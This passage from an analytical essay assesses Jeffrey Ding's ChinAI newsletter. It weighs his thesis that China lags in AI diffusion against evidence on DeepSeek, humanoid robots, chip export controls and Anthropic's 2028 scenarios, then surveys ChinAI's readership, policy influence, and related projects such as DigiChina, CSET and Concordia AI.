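Early in 2025, Chinese hospitals, local governments and the military seemed to be adopting DeepSeek all at once, which appeared to refute Ding's thesis. When he asked how they were doing it, he found that they often used an "all-in-one machine", a computer sold with the model already installed.

A Leiphone review of the year, featured in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* (issue 348), describes these machines as "things of the past" after four months. Some ran only smaller, weaker versions of DeepSeek's models, and buyers often could not update the software without new hardware. Many customers had wanted good publicity more than a working system, and many companies gave up when they realised they lacked the skills to maintain one. This is good evidence that announcements overstated real use, but weaker evidence that use collapsed, because a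 hospital that abandons its machine may rent the same model through the cloud.

The same review describes cloud providers that took 20 per cent of a computing project and booked all of the revenue to raise their share prices. Anyone who measures China's compute by company announcements will therefore probably overcount.

Issue 301, from February 2025, covered a test of 18 outside services that offered DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any company could run it. According to Finadium's *ChinAI* summary, the benchmarking group SuperCLUE found that Perplexity and two other international platforms ran R1 better than the Chinese platforms SiliconFlow and Luchen. A Chinese invention worked better on those foreign services, as Ding would predict, but the test was preliminary and came about a month after R1's release.

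Lucia (2026) reported in *Better Models Aren't Enough* that by September 2026 Chinese AI companies had shifted to competing on cost, products and paying users rather than on having the best model. Ding had been saying for years that these were the hard part.

### Fifteen minutes on a towel

Ding writes that whenever he lectures on the diffusion deficit, a man in the audience asks about China's lead in embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine such as a humanoid robot. He dedicated issue 372, *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026), to that man. In it, he translated an investigation by the business outlet *LatePost*, a week after the robot maker Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai.

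An investment banker told the reporters about visiting a company that investors valued at over 20 billion yuan, or about $3 billion. Its engineers had a robot fold a towel, and after 15 minutes it had not finished. At a bearing factory, the reporters watched another robot take 70 seconds to move one bearing from a tray to a nearby bin. Even ten times that speed would be too slow for factory use, according to the article. Seven Chinese robotics companies had nonetheless passed valuations of 20 billion yuan.

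Robot makers' sales look less healthy when broken down by buyer. Unitree earned less than 10 per cent of its 2025 revenue from industrial uses, and half of that came from corporate tours, so under 5 per cent came from anything like factory work. More than 70 per cent came from research uses. Some of the research customers are centres that film robots at work and hope to sell the data back to robot makers. One centre had bought 80 million yuan's worth of robots and resold some to schools. State-owned enterprises are sometimes a robot company's shareholder, business partner and customer at once, and in one company's prospectus four of the five biggest customers had ties to the state.

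Ding's claim that investors have overrated the robots is well supported. The numbers are weaker evidence of a diffusion deficit, because the article compares the robots with a worker at the carmaker BYD rather than with American robots, which may be no better at handling towels. The article also leaves out conventional factory robots, of which China installs more than any other country.

### Chips and the frontier

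People who believe in the race mostly care about frontier models and the chips that train them. The United States therefore restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Ding objects that these controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to build supply chains that future controls can't reach. He says these drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power. By the same logic, the controls look better if it takes two years, so the dispute is largely about timing.

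China's chipmakers have advanced under the export controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Chinese chips had begun to run strong open models and to train some, and that the controls correlate with faster Chinese production. That correlation fits Ding's prediction but doesn't prove it. Beijing was already funding "national champions" in chips when he wrote his 2018 report. Huawei now leads more than 2,000 companies that aim to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

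The controls also hurt Chinese AI companies. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but still faced major bottlenecks. The chip startups in issue 348 were challenging Nvidia's 4090, which companies use to run models, not the chips used to train the best ones. DeepSeek reportedly gave up training a model on Huawei's chips because they were unstable and exchanged data too slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* also blames the limits of CANN, the software for programming those chips.

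Ding took up CANN in issue 361, after two issues on DeepSeek. Huawei wants programmers to be able to move their work from Nvidia easily, and ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes how it is connecting its chips to PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models. In April 2026 DeepSeek launched its V4 model with what Huawei called "full support" from its chips, as Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. By that summer Asia Society described the shortage of compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", managed partly through extra work by engineers.

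Chinese models have come much closer to American ones than Ding's score of 17 to 33 suggests. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, although the gap felt larger to ChinaTalk, whose article *DeepSeek V4* ranked it first among Chinese open models. DeepSeek released V4 under a permissive licence that lets anyone download and adapt it. In September its successor, V4.1-Flash, narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of coding and agentic tasks, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*. The best American models are still some months ahead, but it is no longer fair to call Chinese model-building "overrated".

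Ding can reply that his argument never depended on who has the best model. But his own theory gives a reason to take Chinese models seriously, since cheap models that anyone can download are well suited to diffusion. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) makes the related point that V4 may not have to perform best to matter geopolitically.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

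On 14 May 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In one scenario the United States has a commanding lead by 2028. In the other China is neck and neck with it, which leads to "authoritarian AI leadership". Anthropic wants more done to keep export-controlled chips from Chinese labs. Ding replied twelve days later in issue 360 of ChinAI, likening the company's certainty to religious dogma.

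Anthropic argues that "we have only a limited period of time" to shape the competition. Ding points out that in January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and jokes that such AI is always two years away. But a scenario set in 2028 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast has slipped, and AI advanced so fast in the rest of 2026 that the joke is now the weakest part of his reply. One reader commented under the issue that Ding had dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

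The deeper disagreement is over how quickly a new capability spreads. Anthropic writes that a government could put a new military capability "onto the field in weeks, not years". Ding replies that armies took decades to electrify and gained most in communications, transport and logistics. He also cites a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". He asks how long a whole economy would need to make that kind of adjustment.

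This is convincing for an economy but not for some military uses, because a few dozen people with a model that finds flaws in software could do great damage without anyone reorganising a factory. Ding partly accepts this, granting "some validity" in a footnote to Anthropic's worry that the Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at hacking. He adds that China's rules on reporting software flaws are vague, and that he doubts AI will help attackers more than defenders.

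Amodei had also claimed that if the two countries' models were equal, China could direct more talent and money to military uses. Ding's case against this claim is stronger, because in a forthcoming paper he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry.

Ding is less persuasive on Anthropic's charge that Chinese labs depend on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). He replies that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books is a poor messenger. Even if he is right, the settlement isn't evidence of how much the labs copied.

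Anthropic also fears that a close contest would discourage companies from being careful. Ding cites research in which the effect of adding competitors depends on how capable they are, and warns that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Several people whom Asia Society met in Shanghai went further and argued that the controls can undermine safety work. They had an obvious interest in getting the controls lifted, and Asia Society also reports that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter.

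### Does Ding choose texts that agree with him?

To some extent, Ding does choose articles that support his thesis. In Issue 372 he openly answers a critic, and the articles on failed DeepSeek machines and idle robots all fit his argument. Investigative reporters also look for hype and waste, so a translator who likes their work will find plenty of both in any country's technology industry, including at American AI companies.

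Ding also includes the other side. One of the two texts he translated for issue 356, on the V4 release, is titled "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". Most of his measures of the diffusion deficit come from surveys and international indexes, so his thesis doesn't depend on the newsletter's articles being representative. The translations are most useful for explaining how adoption fails, such as when a hospital buys a DeepSeek machine that nobody on its staff can maintain.

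## Who reads ChinAI, what has it changed, and how does it differ from similar projects?

ChinAI has a small, specialist audience. In June 2019 it had more than 4,000 subscribers, according to Ding's biography for his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. By the end of that year it had just over 100 paying readers. In 2022 Ding announced in *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)* that it had passed 10,000 subscribers, of whom a little over 180 paid. Total readership had grown faster than paid readership, which is unsurprising because paying subscribers get few extra benefits.

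Growth then seems to have sped up. The commission's *Jeffrey Ding* (2023), a biography for a second hearing that February, lists 12,000 subscribers, and his ChinaFile page (2023) listed 14,000 by June. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so new interest in AI is the most likely reason. *Public Engagement*, an undated page on Ding's website, lists more than 17,000. In 2026 the directory Reletter listed the newsletter as having "hundreds of paid subscribers", without a total.

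ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and US–China relations, is much bigger than ChinAI. According to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, it grew 60 per cent in 2025, to 65,000 subscribers. It is about as old as ChinAI and also began as a student's side project, but its founder has worked on it full time for three years and has hired analysts. In 2025 they published more than 150 editions and about 100 podcast episodes. Ding sends roughly one email a week, often on a narrow subject such as a knife factory, so the difference in readership is weak evidence about quality.

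According to Ding's biographies, his subscribers include "the field's leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists". That is plausible, but it is his own description, and he does not publish a subscriber list.

There is better evidence of what readers like. The most-liked issue of spring 2026 was issue 360, in which Ding argued with Anthropic, an American company, about an essay in English. It had 68 likes on his archive page in early June. The ten issues before it had between 12 and 28 each, and the one on CAICT's safety tests had 15. A few dozen likes are a tiny sample of the readership, though.

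### Three hearings and a footnote

Journalists often cite Ding. His biographies say his "work" has been cited in outlets including *The Washington Post*, the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and *MIT Technology Review*. That work includes his 2018 report and his academic papers, so the biographies don't show how often reporters relied on his translations.

A few cases of modest use are clearer. TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, republished Ding's *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019). Finadium, a consultancy that serves securities firms, summarised issue 301, so SuperCLUE's test of DeepSeek services passed from a Chinese benchmarking group through Ding to people in finance. The Human Rights Foundation retold the story of the university lecturer under the cameras, probably from Ding's translation in issue 357.

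Ding has also testified three times in Washington, twice to the commission and once to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. In his 2019 testimony to the commission, according to CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, he stressed America's advantage in foundational AI and China's "comparative success in adopting business applications". The second point seems to conflict with the diffusion deficit argument he presented to senators four years later. He testified to the commission again in February 2023, at a hearing on how China educates and trains its workforce.

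In his September testimony to the Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) criticised the committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation for using "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times but never "diffusion" or "adoption". He then sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a ranking by the UN's intellectual property agency, into those that measure invention and those that measure the spread of technology. China's average rank was 13.8 on invention and 47.2 on spread.

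The American average ranks were 11.9 and 26.9, so the United States also did worse on spread, by 15 places compared with China's 33. A little over half of China's drop is therefore specific to China, and even that depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. In a simpler comparison, he counted 29 universities in China with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and 159 in the United States.

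Ding advised the senators to "keep calm" and not to overhype Chinese AI. He rejected the claim that regulating AI at home would let China race ahead. He also wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it from 1972 to 1995, and to spend more on community colleges and on helping small businesses adopt AI.

Ding drew on ChinAI for some of his Senate testimony. He told the committee that China still had a large "implementation gap" in making language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses. In a footnote, he cited issue 199 of the newsletter, on a Chinese counterpart to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and issue 236, on the gap itself. He also cited Chinese-language reports from Alibaba's research institute and the trade portal jiqizhixin, and an article by the state news agency Xinhua on China's shortage of AI talent.

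But Ding was citing himself, so this doesn't show that anyone else found the translations useful. Robert Delaney, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, took up another part of the argument, quoting Ding on China's slow adoption of cloud computing and industrial software.

Other witnesses have cited Ding to disagree with him. Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind their foreign rivals. In a statement for the Senate, Huey-Meei Chang cited the article but argued that "the rapid follower is following rapidly" and that China could win without being at the cutting edge. She pointed to a July 2023 study that found the best Chinese models not far behind Western ones. Her assessment has held up better, since DeepSeek has come close to the frontier.

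### Did anyone in Washington change their mind?

There is little evidence that ChinAI has affected policy, although the host of McKinsey Global Institute's podcast complimented it as "influential" when introducing it.

The commission's 2019 annual report came out five months after Ding's testimony and made points similar to those in his 2018 report. According to TechNode (2019), it noted that China's chipmakers were largely inferior and that the country had less AI talent than the United States. But Toner and the China analyst Elsa Kania testified at the same hearing, and Toner also emphasised human capital, so it's impossible to say whose evidence influenced the report. The commission also warned that Chinese AI could "undermine US economic leadership" and give China an advantage in warfare.

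The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard from Ding twice, later used stronger language, close to the opposite of keeping calm. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund AI, cloud and data centre companies at a pace consistent with "U.S. AGI leadership". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give the project a rating that would make it a national priority.

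Ding didn't stop the use of race language, but he may still have had some influence, because the language might have been stronger without him. Between the two reports, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States imposed its first controls on advanced AI chips, and Chinese models improved rapidly. Those events encouraged race language, and a weekly email could hardly outweigh them.

People also use race language for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Yuan Yang, then the *Financial Times*'s China technology correspondent, recalled in an essay Ding recommended in 2019 that the phrase "AI arms race" had caught on in early 2017, before ChinAI existed. She guessed that newsrooms used it because "it sounded scary". In a 2023 article for ChinaFile, Johanna Costigan and Ding argued that American policymakers invoke China's technological strength to win votes, attention or support for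 a bill. If they are right, better translations would not have been enough to stop race language, because an article about the limitations of robots doesn't help a politician who needs a rival to pass a spending bill.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has nevertheless moved towards Ding on one point. Its *Two Loops* (2026) is largely about deployment, and argues that cheap open models will spread through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, and that the data from this use "may compound into advantages that proprietary U.S. models cannot easily replicate". Like Ding, the commission's researchers think that the country with the best model may not gain the most from AI. But they draw the opposite conclusion about China, because they expect its manufacturers to adopt AI widely. Ding may have helped to put adoption on Washington's agenda, but DeepSeek's success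 with open models is at least as good an explanation.

### DigiChina, CSET and Concordia AI

Three other projects also explain Chinese writing on AI to English readers, and they mostly choose different texts.

DigiChina, to which Ding has contributed, focuses on laws and policy. It belongs to a programme at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, according to Reletter's *DigiChina Update*. In April 2023 DigiChina translated China's draft rules on generative AI, and that August it asked specialists to analyse a Chinese expert proposal for an AI law. It still runs such forums. DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference covered Xi Jinping's keynote speech and two government initiatives. A forum gives readers several interpretations of one text, whereas an issue of ChinAI usually gives them Ding's.

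Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates official documents in full, so researchers who need the exact wording can find it. Its translations include a government white paper on technical standards for AI, with appendices that list every existing Chinese AI standard as of January 2018, and the agreement that requires Chinese students on state scholarships abroad to report regularly on their progress. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, by contrast, Ding translated slides of a CAICT report's main points and asked whether any reader wanted to help with the rest.

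CSET also has a tool called Scout, which tracks Chinese-language news and commentary on technology. Users can browse it by topic, read the editors' picks or sign up for email alerts on subjects they choose.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, publishes AI Safety in China, the newsletter that reported the five "red lines". It covers Chinese safety research and governance more steadily than Ding, who may write about safety tests one week and Palantir the next. Concordia also organises meetings in the field, which gives it better access than Ding, a professor in Washington, but also more reason to stay on good terms with the people it covers.

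| Project | What it mainly translates or summarises | Who chooses | Home or funding | What readers use it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinAI | Press articles, think-tank reports, self-media | Ding, sometimes after a reader vote | Readers' tips | Learning how companies and users behave |
| DigiChina | Laws, draft rules, policy documents | Its editors and invited specialists | Stanford | Understanding what a rule requires |
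| CSET | Official plans and standards, in full | Its analysts | Georgetown | Quoting official aims |
| Concordia AI | AI safety research and governance | Its own staff | Independent, in Beijing | Following the Chinese safety field |

CSET and ChinAI have both covered AI in Chinese factories. ETO, the CSET group that runs Scout, included CSET's translation of China's policy for AI in manufacturing, with its "big push" for AI agents, among the editors' picks in *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026). The policy sets out what the government wants factories to do, but on its own it would make Chinese industry look further along than it is. ChinAI's issue 372 describes how slowly a robot worked in a real bearing factory, though the article gives little idea of how hard the government is pushing.

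Official documents are also easier to cite. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, Kyle Chan linked to DigiChina's translation of the 2017 national AI plan and CSET's translation of the government's 2025 "AI Plus" policy. A witness can quote a plan as a statement of what Beijing intends, while a WeChat article shows what one reporter found, and Ding's translation of it is unofficial. Citations in government documents may therefore understate how much people read ChinAI.

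The people behind the American projects know one another well. CSET counts both Ding and Toner, its director of strategy, among its own witnesses at the 2019 hearing, and Ding was a research fellow there late that year. The anonymous contributor to issue 73 of ChinAI doubted that a Chinese rival to GitHub would succeed, using an argument from an article that Toner and Lorand Laskai had written for a DigiChina report. Such borrowing is useful, and ChinAI credited it openly, but it makes agreement between these projects weaker confirmation than it looks.

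### New newsletters and instant translation

People who want to follow Chinese AI in English now have more choice. In 2026, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute started a newsletter written by Alex Colville. According to Reletter's *AI Under Heaven*, it uses primary sources to track Chinese AI, especially how the technology serves the country's aims at home and abroad. Early subjects included the Chinese foreign ministry's campaign for "digital sovereignty". In May 2026, Ding recommended another newcomer to his readers, the China AI Bulletin, which was then on its third issue.

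In 2025 ChinaTalk estimated that "maybe three people" wrote full time in English about China's AI industry, and argued that the subject needed more than machine-translated headlines. Ding would not count as one of the three, because he has a university job.

Readers can now translate a WeChat article in seconds, which removes much of the original reason for a newsletter of translations, but they still have to know that the article exists and whether to trust the outlet. Ding said in *Around the Horn (21st episode)* that the purpose of ChinAI is to "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing", and an outsider can't use software to find that material without knowing what to ask. When ChinAI previewed an article on machines overtaking humans as a source of web traffic, Ding explained that its publisher, Naojiti, was a technology outlet in Tianjin whose work on cooling data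 centres he had translated before. Scout's editors also help people find material, but an alert only covers topics that a user has already thought of.

The article about programmers over 35 in issue 184 is an example of what such an alert would miss. It repeats a joke that older programmers should report for work as drivers for the ride-hailing company Didi. It also explains the Chinese word for a big technology company, *dachang* (大厂), which literally means "big factory". Xia Bingqing, a professor in Shanghai who studies these workers, traces the word to their jobs becoming as repetitive as assembly-line work. A good chatbot could explain the term to anyone who asked, but few people who follow Chinese AI policy would have come across it.

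Ding's favourite issues from that year included one on memes mocking AI's failures and one on an online group for people who want to depend less on technology. Ministries don't issue plans on these topics, so CSET and DigiChina would have had little reason to translate writing on them.
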